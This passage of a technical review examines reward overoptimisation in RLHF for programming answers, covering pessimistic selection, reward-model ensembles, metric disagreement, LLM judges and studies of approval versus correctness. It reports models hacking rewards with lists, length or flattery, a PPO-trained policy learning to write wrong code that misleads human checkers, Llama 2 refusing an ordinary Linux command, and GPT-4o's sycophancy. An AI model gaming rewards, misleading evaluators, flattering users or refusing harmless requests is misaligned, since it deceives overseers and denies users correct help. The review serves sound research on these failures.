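| ArmoRM, 7 billion | 13.1 / 12.4 | 16.2 / 21.1 | 21.7 / 26.7 |

The clearest benefit is on GSM8K with the weakest reward model, where best-of-n made answers worse. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error, about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 to 6 on the other tests. The pessimistic results also use the best β for each case. None of the tasks involved code.

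Pessimism can reject a good answer when its high score is deserved. If the answer that scored 10 had been the only correct one, the rule would have missed it 99% of the time. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) therefore adjusts the degree of caution for each question, using the shape of the upper end of its scores. This did better than fixed rules across tests of maths, multiple-choice reasoning and human preference, for a range of policies and reward models.

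*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the reward model itself pessimistic through additional fine-tuning. A policy trained on the pessimistic reward did better without a KL penalty than with one, whereas the penalty helped a lot with the ordinary reward.

### Ensembles and shared errors

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. Coste and colleagues trained five on identical data, varying only the random starting values and the order of the examples, and combined their scores in three ways:

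- mean: the average of the five scores
- worst case: the lowest score
- uncertainty-weighted: the average minus w times the variance of the scores

Suppose four members of a five-member ensemble give a string of backticks a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give a sound answer 1.5. The mean ranks the backticks higher, 2 to 1.5. The worst-case rule ranks the sound answer higher, 1.5 to 1, as does the uncertainty-weighted rule with w at 0.5, 1.5 to 0. If all five members had given the backticks a 6, all three rules would have ranked the backticks higher.

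A 7-billion-parameter gold model scored the results. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles improved the final quality of best-of-n by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with a quarter of the labels reversed. Quality declined under the mean rule when the labels were noisy, but showed no decline up to n = 12,500 under the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules. With PPO, those two rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, eliminated it with no visible loss of quality.

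Training several reward models takes a lot of compute, but *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) got similar gold scores from one model with three output layers.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They compared ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning with ensembles whose members had also been pretrained separately. Pretraining is the earlier stage in which a model learns from general text, and it takes much more compute. On summaries, best-of-n with a single reward model beat the starting model 85.3% of the time, as scored by a larger reward model. The rate was 87.3% with the fine-tuning ensemble and 90% with the pretraining ensemble. Members agreed less as the policy moved away from its starting point, and this disagreement makes an ensemble useful.

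Even the pretraining ensembles shared some errors. About 8% of both preferred and rejected replies in the dialogue data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's replies were lists. Summaries doubled in length, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. When the policy was rewarded for factual consistency, its summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree about close calls but extrapolate in the same direction on answers far from the training data, where disagreement would be most useful.

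A general-purpose language model acting as judge detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model did. The larger reward model had learned from the same preferences as the ensemble, so the two probably shared some mistakes.

In the selection example, where quality and error have equal variance, best-of-100 with one reward model gives an expected quality of 1.8. Averaging five models with independent errors would raise this to 2.3. If half of the error variance is shared by all the models, five models would reach 2.0, and even an unlimited number would reach only about 2.05. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the policy trained on it converges to the one that is best under the biased average.

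This is a serious limitation for votes. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, so the mistakes had no common direction, but voters' mistakes often have one. If many voters upvote Java code that accepts every security certificate, five reward models trained on those votes will probably all learn to score such code highly. Because their scores agree, an uncertainty penalty will barely lower them. The variance within the ensemble reflects only how unsure the models are about what voters would prefer, so it can't show whether the voters were right.

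### New comparisons on the policy's own answers

In online RLHF, developers update the reward model during training. After some optimisation, they sample pairs of answers from the current policy, ask people to compare them, retrain the reward model with the new labels and resume optimising the policy. Coste and colleagues kept their reward models fixed and left open whether ensembles would help as much in online RLHF.

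New comparisons are valuable because optimisation makes the reward model's worst errors more common in the answers being compared. In the earlier example, one in a thousand of the starting model's answers had a badly overrated flaw. Only about one in 500 random pairs from that model will set a flawed answer against a sound one, compared with nearly half of the pairs drawn from best-of-1,000 output. Each of these labels also has a large effect on the reward model. When it scores the flawed answer five points above the sound one and a labeler prefers the sound one, the gradient is 0.99, close to its maximum of 1.

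The repair covers only the answers that the current policy gives. Further training may lead the policy to another error, so developers need to repeat the process and still limit how far the policy moves between rounds. The ceiling that Aouad and colleagues derived doesn't show how much this could gain, because it assumes that someone chooses the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards. They leave adaptive collection to future work.

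An archive of old votes doesn't cover the new kinds of answers a policy produces during training, because voters judged only answers that people had posted. Another million archived pairs would mostly add answers of the kind the reward model already handles well. Developers could in principle post the policy's answers and wait for votes, but the site now has few active users, and the new votes would also depend on each answer's position and timing.

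New labels also repeat any mistake the labelers share. Another hundred labelers would probably prefer `list(set(items))` by about the same margin, unless they ran the code before choosing.

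## A model trained on Stack Overflow scores, and metrics that disagree

Developers who train a model on votes need some measure other than the reward to tell whether its answers have improved. In *Reinforcement learning for question answering in programming domain using public community scoring*, Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk (2024) tried several such measures on GPT Neo, an open language model with 125 million parameters, less than a fiftieth the size of StackLLaMA. The reward rose during training, the usual text metrics hardly changed, and the measures often disagreed about which answers were good.

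### Data and reward models

Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk used Stack Overflow questions tagged "python" that were about API usage, meaning how to use a library's functions. They dropped every question and answer that contained an image, a link or code, because they knew of no established way to grade generated code. This left 6,946 entries for training and 1,000 for validation. The validation questions were all posted after 14 December 2021.

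The filter made the texts easier to compare, but it also removed much of what programmers look for in an answer. It would have excluded an answer that showed `list(dict.fromkeys(items))` as code but kept one that described the method in words.

After SFT on the remaining answers, the researchers trained two reward models, both starting from the SFT model. The regression model predicted a score for a single answer. To set that score, they divided the answer's votes by the number of answers to the question, set extreme values to 1 or −1, and scaled the rest in between. An answer with six votes on a page with three answers would have a value of 2 before the last two steps. The division was meant to correct for a question's age and popularity, but the number of answers is only a rough guide to how many people saw the page.

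The pairwise model used the Bradley–Terry loss. Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk applied almost the same logarithmic vote rule as Askell and colleagues, and compared each answer with the highest-voted answer to the same question. Most questions had only one answer left after filtering, so this produced 1,804 pairs. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs did little better than chance.

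To get more data, the researchers had the SFT model write 6,872 answers to questions that had only one. They treated all of these as poor, including any that were correct, because most generated answers were wrong or uninformative. In the regression data, they gave each a random score close to −0.5. Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk explain in a shorter conference version that the pairwise data used the generated answers as the worse ones.

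Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk then trained the policy using PPO with an adjustable KL penalty and a target divergence of 6. Training was stable with the regression reward but failed to converge with the pairwise reward, where the policy began to produce repeated words and incoherent sentences. They don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that the pairwise scores varied about 12 times as much as the regression scores, so a KL penalty with the same starting coefficient would have restrained the policy much less, at least until the training code raised the coefficient. All PPO results below come from the regression reward.

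### Metrics that count shared words

Each model wrote ten answers to every validation question. The researchers scored these answers with both reward models and with standard text metrics, which compare an answer with a reference, in this case the Stack Overflow answer. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) defines the main families of these metrics.

- BLEU measures how many of an answer's sequences of one to four words also occur in the reference, and penalises answers that are too short. SacreBLEU is a standardised implementation of it.
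- ROUGE-1 counts shared single words and ROUGE-2 shared two-word sequences. Both combine the share of the answer found in the reference with the share of the reference found in the answer.
- BERTScore compares the numerical representations that a language model gives to each token, so "delete" can partly match "remove".

Suppose the reference for the list question is "Pass the list to dict.fromkeys and convert the result back to a list." A correct alternative is "Loop over the items and keep each one only when it first appears." The two sentences share only "the" and "and", so the alternative has a ROUGE-1 of 0.15 and a ROUGE-2 of zero. The wrong answer "Pass the list to set and convert the result back to a list" differs from the reference by one word and has a ROUGE-1 of 0.92 and a ROUGE-2 of 0.83. BERTScore would probably favour the wrong answer too, because nearly every token has an exact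 match in the reference.

### Higher reward, same overlap

The table gives averages over the ten answers, except in the last row. GPT Neo 2.7B is a larger version with 2.7 billion parameters.

| | GPT Neo 125M | After SFT | After PPO | GPT Neo 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SacreBLEU | 0.043 | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.046 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.182 | 0.190 | 0.188 | 0.191 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.023 | 0.028 |
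| BERTScore | 0.942 | 0.948 | 0.949 | 0.942 |
| Regression reward | −0.148 | 0.126 | 0.187 | −0.112 |
| Pairwise reward | −1.012 | −0.017 | 0.396 | −0.037 |
| Best regression reward in ten tries | 0.275 | 0.375 | 0.371 | 0.320 |

From SFT to PPO, the average regression reward rose by 0.061, or about 0.7 standard deviations. ROUGE-1 fell by 0.002, or about 0.03 standard deviations, while SacreBLEU and BERTScore rose by similarly tiny amounts. Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk report these two gains as statistically significant, but with 10,000 answers per model, even a difference too small for any reader to notice can be significant.

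The pairwise reward also rose, although PPO had not trained on it. This is some evidence that the policy did more than exploit quirks of the regression model, but it is weak because both reward models learned from the same votes and generated answers and may share mistakes.

PPO raised the average reward, but the best reward in ten tries fell from 0.375 to 0.371, and the scores varied less. PPO seems to have made the SFT model's higher-scoring kinds of answers more common without finding better ones. Best-of-10 sampling from the SFT model would have given twice the reward of a single answer from the PPO model, with no further training.

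### Ranking the useful answers

Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk also read the answers to 100 randomly chosen questions and marked each one as useful or not. They used these labels to test how near the top each metric ranked a useful answer. A question scores 1 if the highest-ranked useful answer comes first, 1/3 if it comes third, and zero if none of the ten answers is useful. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average score over all questions.

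| Metric used for ranking | GPT Neo 125M | After SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SacreBLEU | 0.411 | 0.371 | 0.326 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.479 | 0.453 | 0.409 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.401 | 0.445 | 0.422 |
| BERTScore | 0.291 | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| Regression reward | 0.402 | 0.387 | 0.430 |
| Pairwise reward | 0.430 | 0.379 | 0.353 |

These results don't fit well with the paper's argument that conventional metrics are inadequate for programming answers. ROUGE-1 ranked the answers of the original model and the SFT model better than either reward model did. The regression reward was best only on the PPO model's answers, where it led ROUGE-2 by less than 0.01. With 100 questions, each figure probably has a standard error of around 0.04, so most gaps within a column could be due to chance.

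The researchers compared the metrics using Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two metrics order the same items. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. If one metric ranks four answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, the correlation is 0.6. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 correlated strongly, as expected. BERTScore had little, no or negative correlation with the other metrics. The two reward models hardly correlated with each other, although both were trained on Stack Overflow votes.

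If two metrics are uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations with true quality can add up to at most 1, so those correlations can't both exceed 0.71. The correlation between the two reward models was near zero, so at least one of them must have been a mediocre measure of quality, but the correlation doesn't show which.

### Testing the claims

The reward models' validation accuracies, 93% for regression and 95% for pairs, are far higher than the 70% that Singhal and colleagues reached on Stack Exchange votes. The generated answers may explain much of the gap. If each generated answer formed one pair, those pairs made up 6,872 of the 8,676, or 79%. A model that recognised every machine-written answer and matched votes on 70% of the remaining pairs would score 94% overall. This is an inference from the dataset sizes, since Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk don't report accuracy on human pairs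 separately.

The regression accuracy has a similar weakness. It counts a prediction as right if it has the correct sign. Human answers on Stack Overflow rarely have negative scores, while almost all the generated answers had negative targets, so getting the sign right is nearly the same as telling whether a human or a model wrote the answer.

This explanation doesn't fit the average score of 0.126 that the SFT model's answers received on new questions. A regression model that had learned to recognise the SFT model's writing should have scored them near −0.5. The researchers may have used different sampling settings for the two batches of answers, or the data for measuring accuracy may have contained few generated answers. In the second case, a model that always predicted a positive score would have been right most of the time, and the 93% accuracy would still be weak evidence that the regression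 model could tell good human answers from bad ones.

The MRR figures can't show whether PPO made answers more useful, because they measure how well a metric ranks one model's answers. If one of a model's ten answers is useful and the metric ranks it first, the MRR is 1. If another model gives five useful answers out of ten, but the metric ranks a useless one first and a useful one second, the MRR is 0.5, although a user of the second model is five times as likely to get a useful answer.

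MRR also depends on how many of the answers are useful. If exactly one answer in ten were useful for every question, a random order would give an MRR of 0.29. If two were useful, it would give 0.43, the same as the regression reward on the PPO model's answers. The researchers could have tested the training directly by using their labels to compare the share of useful answers before and after PPO, but they published only the rankings.

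Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk also describe the small model's gains as comparable to the performance of GPT Neo 2.7B, which is more than 20 times larger. But they fine-tuned only the small model on Stack Overflow answers, so the comparison mixes the effect of size with the effect of that training. After SFT alone, the small model already scored higher than the large one on SacreBLEU, BERTScore and both rewards. SFT raised the regression reward by 0.274, more than four times as much as PPO did.

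The study shows that a reward learned from votes can rise noticeably while word overlap stays flat. The policy may have exploited the reward model, or its answers may have improved in ways that ROUGE can't detect. If a policy switched from the wrong answer about `set` to the correct one about looping over the items, ROUGE-1 would fall from 0.92 to 0.15 even though the answer was better. ROUGE-1 would also fall if the policy switched to empty reassurance that the reward model scored highly. Only an independent judgement of the answers could tell these cases apart.

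### Objective mismatch

Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, call the general problem objective mismatch. They took the term from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict how its surroundings will respond and uses the predictions to choose its actions. Training makes the predictions more accurate, but that doesn't always lead to better actions.

In RLHF, no equation links the reward model's accuracy, the policy's reward and the final evaluation results, though developers often assume that they will rise together. Lambert and Calandra give the example of Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which refused to answer "How do I kill a Linux process", treating an ordinary command as a request to do harm. Training that rewarded caution had apparently gone past the point where it was useful.

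Mismatch between the reward model and the policy arises partly from engineering habits. Developers spend a lot of compute looking for stable runs in which the reward keeps climbing, but a reward model that makes such runs easy to get doesn't necessarily give scores that match later evaluations. In the GPT Neo study, for example, the researchers reported PPO results only for the regression reward because it trained stably, although the MRR table gives little reason to think it ranked answers better. The pairwise reward was slightly better at ranking the original model's answers, and the two were almost equal on the SFT model's answers.

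The usual check on the link between the reward model and the evaluation is accuracy on held-out preferences. *The Alignment Ceiling* puts this accuracy at 60–75% at most in common practice. Nobody knows how much of the remaining disagreement comes from noise in people's preferences and how much from error in the reward model, so it is hard to say whether a given accuracy is good.

Lambert and Calandra think that the link between the policy and the evaluation contributes least to mismatch, but that developers can see mismatch most easily there, by plotting evaluation results against reward during training. They recommend keeping the evaluation fixed while changing the reward model or the training method. Otherwise the parts become correlated and the comparison loses its meaning. In the GPT Neo study, Stack Overflow supplied both the votes behind the reward and the reference answers behind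 ROUGE, so even if the reward and ROUGE had agreed, they would not have been fully independent measures. DPO removes the gap between the reward model and the policy by merging them, but developers still have to choose the preference data and the evaluation.

### Judges with a reference answer

Many evaluators now use a language model to judge programming answers. In direct comparisons, these judges usually agree with people better than overlap metrics do. In *Deep Assessment of Code Review Generation Approaches* (2025), the Spearman correlation with human scores was 0.22 for BLEU, 0.25 for ROUGE, and 0.47 and 0.49 for two language-model judges. *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025) found the same ordering on four sets of software tasks, where an ensemble of judges outperformed ROUGE-L and every other metric tested. Neither study covered answers to questions,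 and a correlation of 0.49 still leaves a lot of disagreement.

Judge models agree with experts more often when they are given a reference answer. In *StackEval*, Shah, Genc and Araci (2024) collected 925 Stack Overflow questions and had judge models grade model-written answers from 0 to 3, where 2 means that the user could proceed without further help. Experts labelled the answers to 136 of the questions. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with them about whether an answer was acceptable 78.3% of the time without a reference and 83.6% with one. Asking it to reason step by step lowered agreement to 73.9% without a reference, but agreement was 84.4% when it also had a reference.

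However, the judge and the experts both used the accepted answer with the most votes as their reference. If that answer were `list(set(items))`, both might mark down a correct alternative, and their agreement would hide the error. This risk is not negligible. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), evaluators chose the best answer from the text alone, without votes or names, and their choice matched Stack Overflow's only 66% of the time.

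*Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt, 2026) avoided this by having an expert write the references. The team took 170 questions from a beginners' Python course and rejected BLEU and ROUGE because good answers vary too much in wording. They instead built a judge that checks whether an answer covers the reference's main teaching points. For example, one student had written `math.radians(x1)` without storing the result, and a good answer has to point that out, however it is worded. On 100 answers, the judge gave exactly the expert's score 55% of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 92% of the time, with a Spearman correlation of 0.80. But the team had adjusted the judge's instructions on those same 100 answers, so agreement on new ones would probably be lower.

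Language-model judges seem to agree with people more when comparing whole systems than when scoring single answers. *DeepRepoQA* (2026) compared a panel of three language models with three human experts on questions about code repositories, and the two panels agreed on 88.2% of comparisons between systems. Ranking systems is easier because averaging over many questions cancels a judge's random errors, but training needs a score for every answer. In *Never Come Up Empty* (2025), two experienced programmers rated 54 pairs of answers to developers' questions, and GPT-4o's agreement with them was only moderate.

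### Rubrics written by experts

Other evaluators break the judgement into small checks. *RubberDuckBench* (Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues, 2026) provides detailed marking schemes for 15 questions about real code, each of which took an average of 12 hours of work. One question asks whether two ways of reading a value from a table of keys behave differently. An answer could correctly begin "Yes, there is a difference if the key is missing" or "No, there is no difference if the key is present", so comparing words would be useless. Three people who applied the schemes separately agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.991, where 1 is perfect. A language model applying them reached only 0.709, and in some cases its scores were off by more than 20%.

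Simpler checks narrow this gap. In *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote about ten yes-or-no criteria for each of 124 questions about a codebase. On 200 gradings across all the benchmark's tasks, three judge models agreed with people at a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 to 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion, and the best system passed on 41% of the questions.

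High agreement of this kind shows that the judge can detect whether an answer contains a stated point, but not that the experts listed the right points. If a rubric for the list question omitted order, people and judges would agree that `list(set(items))` passes. Unless someone weights the points, a rubric also makes some count more than they should. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) describes a judge for questions about documentation from the data company Databricks. The judge separates critical facts from supporting and trivial ones, which improved its agreement with people by 6% on average.

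### Developers' own preferences

Judges do much worse at predicting which answer a working developer will choose. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, tested 13 automated judges on choices that developers had made while using coding tools. They showed each pair in both orders and, for the figures in the table, discarded cases where the judge's choice changed with the order. Two of the 13 were reward models, which score each answer separately, so order does not affect them.

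| Agreement with the developer's choice | Code completion | Code edits | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best judge | 68% | 56% | 67% |
| Better of the two reward models | 61% | 47% | 53% |
| Majority of human annotators | 83% | 67% | 70% |

The human figures come from only 30 examples per column, so the small gap in chat may not be real. Discarding inconsistent judgements also raises the judges' scores. When these judgements counted as errors, no judge got more than 58% right in chat. The reward models scored close to chance on edits and chat, which suggests that general reward models may be poorly suited to training coding assistants.

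In chat, the judges favoured longer explanations of code, while developers favoured shorter ones. Developers might therefore have disliked the answers from both policies in Singhal and colleagues' experiments, where model judges rated answers from a policy trained on length alone about as highly as answers from one trained on votes. Stack Overflow's *Who watches the watchers?* (2025) lists preferences for wordy answers and for whichever answer comes first among the known biases of model judges, and Burghardt and colleagues found similar biases in the site's voters. A policy that exploits these biases could gain votes, reward and a good evaluation.

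More capable judges don't clearly solve this. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) studied judges of code summaries, commit messages (short notes that explain a change to a program) and code readability. Earlier studies had compared a judge with the median of several human ratings, which is smoother than any one person's ratings. The paper made the comparison fairer by measuring how well each person matched the median of the others. The best judges from the original studies fell below this human baseline on all three tasks. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently do better.

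Some judges had seemed to beat humans on items where people disagreed. When He et al. put a held-out person in the judge's place for code summaries, they found the same apparent advantage, which came from selecting items on which the remaining raters disagreed. Such items are common. For nearly half of the commit messages, the six raters' scores differed by at least two points on a 0-to-4 scale. A single score for each answer, whether from votes, a reward model or a judge, can't represent that disagreement, and a policy trained on such scores will learn to please some readers at the expense of others.

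## Programming answers that win approval without being correct

A reward model that predicted people's approval perfectly would still reward wrong answers whenever people approved of them.

An answer wins approval when someone who saw it votes for it, rates it highly or accepts it. An answer is correct if its code does what the question asks on every valid input and its explanation is true. It is useful if it helps the asker finish the task. In the list example, `list(set(items))` with a friendly explanation can win approval without being correct. An answer that recommends `dict.fromkeys` but misspells a variable is incorrect but still useful, because the asker can fix it in seconds.

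### ChatGPT's answers in 2023

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, gave 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They picked similar numbers of conceptual, how-to and debugging questions, and balanced popular questions against little-read ones and old against new. Two researchers spent about 216 hours labelling the answers sentence by sentence, checking them against the accepted human answer, documentation and tutorials.

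The study found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers and unnecessary material in 77%. The answers averaged 266 tokens, compared with 214 for the human ones. Just over half of the incorrect answers misunderstood the question or a concept in it, and 28% contained faulty code. Most of the code errors were faulty logic or misuse of a library, which a reader can easily miss, and only 2% were syntax errors. ChatGPT was fully correct on 55% of popular questions but only 42% of little-read ones, so it did worst on subjects that few other people were likely to have checked.

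The 52% figure comes from a strict rule that counted an answer as incorrect if it contained any false statement. Kabir and colleagues used the accepted human answers as a reference and didn't check them for errors in the same way, so the study has no human error rate to compare with ChatGPT's.

In a second experiment, 12 programmers, 11 of them students, compared ChatGPT's answers with human answers to up to eight questions. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight. The researchers gave both answers the same formatting and didn't say which was which. Participants had 20 minutes in total and could run code and search the web, though not Stack Overflow. All of them ran code from at least one answer, but they still failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time.

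The raters preferred the human answer in 65% of the 56 pairs and gave human answers higher marks for correctness, 4.4 out of 5 compared with 3.2 for ChatGPT's. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were wrong, so they chose a wrong ChatGPT answer in roughly 27% of all pairs. That 77% is only somewhat higher than the 63% of questions ChatGPT got wrong, and because the raters preferred only about 20 ChatGPT answers, the difference could easily be chance.

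Seven of the 12 participants attributed their mistakes to ChatGPT's thorough, readable and apparently logical explanations. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missed errors. An analysis of 2,000 more questions found that ChatGPT's answers were more formal and more positive in tone than human ones, and contained fewer warnings about side effects. A reward model trained on these participants' judgements would usually favour the correct human answer, but it would also score an answer somewhat higher for a polished explanation, whether or not the code worked.

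### Newer models and the people who check them

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so its error rate is weak evidence about current models. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) compared solutions to programming problems and found fewer bugs in those written by models than in those written by humans. But those problems were self-contained exercises, and answering a real question also requires diagnosing the asker's problem.

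*Between the Commits* (2026) examined statements that AI systems made while writing an entire codebase. About 94% of the checkable factual claims were accurate, as were roughly 90% of the explanations of how something worked or why it had failed, but only about 80% of the proposals for a design or a fix. Two AI models scored the statements. A human researcher checked 400 of their verdicts and agreed with between 93% and 98% of them, depending on the category.

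These rates apply to single statements, while Kabir and colleagues counted whole answers. If each statement had an independent 94% chance of being accurate, 46% of ten-statement answers would contain at least one error, not far below the 52% that Kabir and colleagues found in 2023. Errors probably cluster in the harder answers, which would lower that share, but high accuracy per statement doesn't guarantee that most long answers are free of errors.

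The people checking the answers haven't clearly improved. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, 2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are lines of code stating a condition that a program should satisfy at that point. They recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, and they were about equally confident in both cases.

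Suppose the programmers approved every incorrect assertion they misjudged. They would then approve correct assertions 74% of the time and incorrect ones 51% of the time. Training on these approvals would favour correct assertions by 23 percentage points on average. But if a certain style of explanation raised approval by 30 percentage points, an incorrect assertion in that style would win approval more often than a correct one without it.

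Running the code helps people judge it, at least when the result is visible. *BigCodeArena* (2025), a platform where users compare programs after running them, describes two models that each wrote a photo gallery website. Users struggled to tell from the code which was better, but once both sites were running, one clearly worked better. A flaw in how a program handles passwords or rare inputs would be harder to see on the screen.

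### Training a model on a few simple tests

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when training rewards a program for passing the checks that a hurried evaluator would make. They used APPS, a set of difficult algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

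The researchers had too few human evaluations of code to train a reward model, so they observed how their evaluators worked and designed a reward to imitate them. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. The researchers therefore set the training reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest APPS tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were those that most programs from the starting model passed. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, compared with 0.63 between two people's judgements and 0.49 between true correctness and human judgements.

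The starting policy was a 7-billion-parameter code model that had already learned to imitate correct solutions. Ten students with Python experience judged programs from before and after PPO training, without knowing which model had written them. They had ten minutes per program, could run it on their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Before PPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
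| Share of wrong programs that evaluators approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points while correctness barely changed. If about 65% of the programs were wrong both before and after training, the rise in approval of wrong programs would account for about 12 of those points. The evaluators put slightly more effort into checking the later programs, spending 558 seconds compared with 540 and writing slightly more tests. Nine of the ten evaluators made more errors on the programs written after training, although with so few people the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

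Wen and colleagues identified three changes in the code after training. Wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while some wrong programs from the trained model passed all three to five tests the evaluator wrote. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled branches and loops, so evaluators relied on tests instead of following the logic. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first.

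One problem asked whether a cinema clerk who starts with no cash could give change to everyone in a queue. The starting model's program checked the previous two customers' banknotes, which obviously fails near the front of the queue. An evaluator spotted the error. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no line that was so obviously wrong, and it passed all five of the evaluator's tests.

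The evaluators didn't reuse the two training tests, but their own tests were similar. A policy rewarded for handling `[1, 2, 2, 3]` and `[5, 5]` could learn to write `list(set(items))`, which will usually also pass an evaluator's test on `[1, 1, 2]`.

Wen and colleagues also trained a policy with a reward for passing all the APPS tests. Correctness then improved, and the approval of wrong programs rose much less. This points to the narrow reward, rather than PPO as such, as the main cause. (Full test suites have weaknesses of their own, which matter more as policies become better at finding them.)

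### Truncated questions and a disputed result

The study's other experiments used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The policy chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. The reward came from models trained on human judgements, either of similar arguments or of general chatbot replies. Approval of wrong answers rose by about 24 points with both kinds of reward model, and accuracy again hardly changed. After training, the policy invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

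Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in these experiments when they tried to build on the code. They described them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in the 2026 blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The training code cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened passages and classified 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward models' input left out the passage entirely. The policy therefore usually couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward models couldn't check whether it had, which left little to reward except persuasive argument.

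The critics reran the question-answering setting that used the general reward model. With the original set-up, they reproduced the rise in reward and the slight fall in accuracy. The trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, had the policy reason before it answered and revised the reward model's instructions. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with a fall from about 52% to about 50% in the original experiment.

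Another run kept the newer model and the revised instructions but shortened the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it can't fully explain the original decline. Chandna and colleagues didn't separate the effects of the new model and the new instructions. They also define reward hacking more narrowly than usual, as rising reward with falling accuracy, so a policy that gained reward while its accuracy stayed at chance would not count.

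The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault. Its code truncated about 35% of the problem descriptions and limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that was harder to read. The critics did not retrain the programming policy or repeat any of the human evaluations. They said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

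The original team replied that the flaws in the reward were deliberate. It argued that real evaluators with three minutes can't check a long passage either, and that it had neither instructed the policy to deceive people nor rewarded it for deception. It added that popular training software commonly truncates text and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. It accepted that people could disagree about where to draw the line between intended and unintended deception. The reply is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a model of weak supervision, but a poor defence of the paper's description of the set-up as standard practice, because the paper did not mention that most of the questions had become unanswerable.

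The programming result remains more credible than the question-answering one because its reward came from running the program rather than from a reward model that lacked information. The policy trained on all the tests presumably worked under the same length limits, yet it improved and misled evaluators far less. Truncation alone is therefore unlikely to explain why the two rewards led to different results. The ten students' verdicts also remain valid evidence about the programs they saw, regardless of how training produced those programs.

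The experiment used one small model, ten evaluators and a reward made from two tests. It supports the claim that optimising for a few shallow checks can produce wrong code that passes similar checks by people, but it doesn't establish how often this happens in ordinary preference training. The critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in deployed products.

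### Thumbs up as a reward

The best-known example of such a product is the version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. Users complained that it was too flattering and agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

In a longer account, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened its primary reward signal.

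Adding a second reward can cause a flattering reply to score higher than an honest one, even if the added reward is right most of the time. Suppose the added reward predicts users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the flattering reply scores 2 points higher on it but 1 point lower on the primary reward. If the total reward is a weighted average of the two, the flattering reply gets the higher total whenever the added reward has more than a third of the weight.

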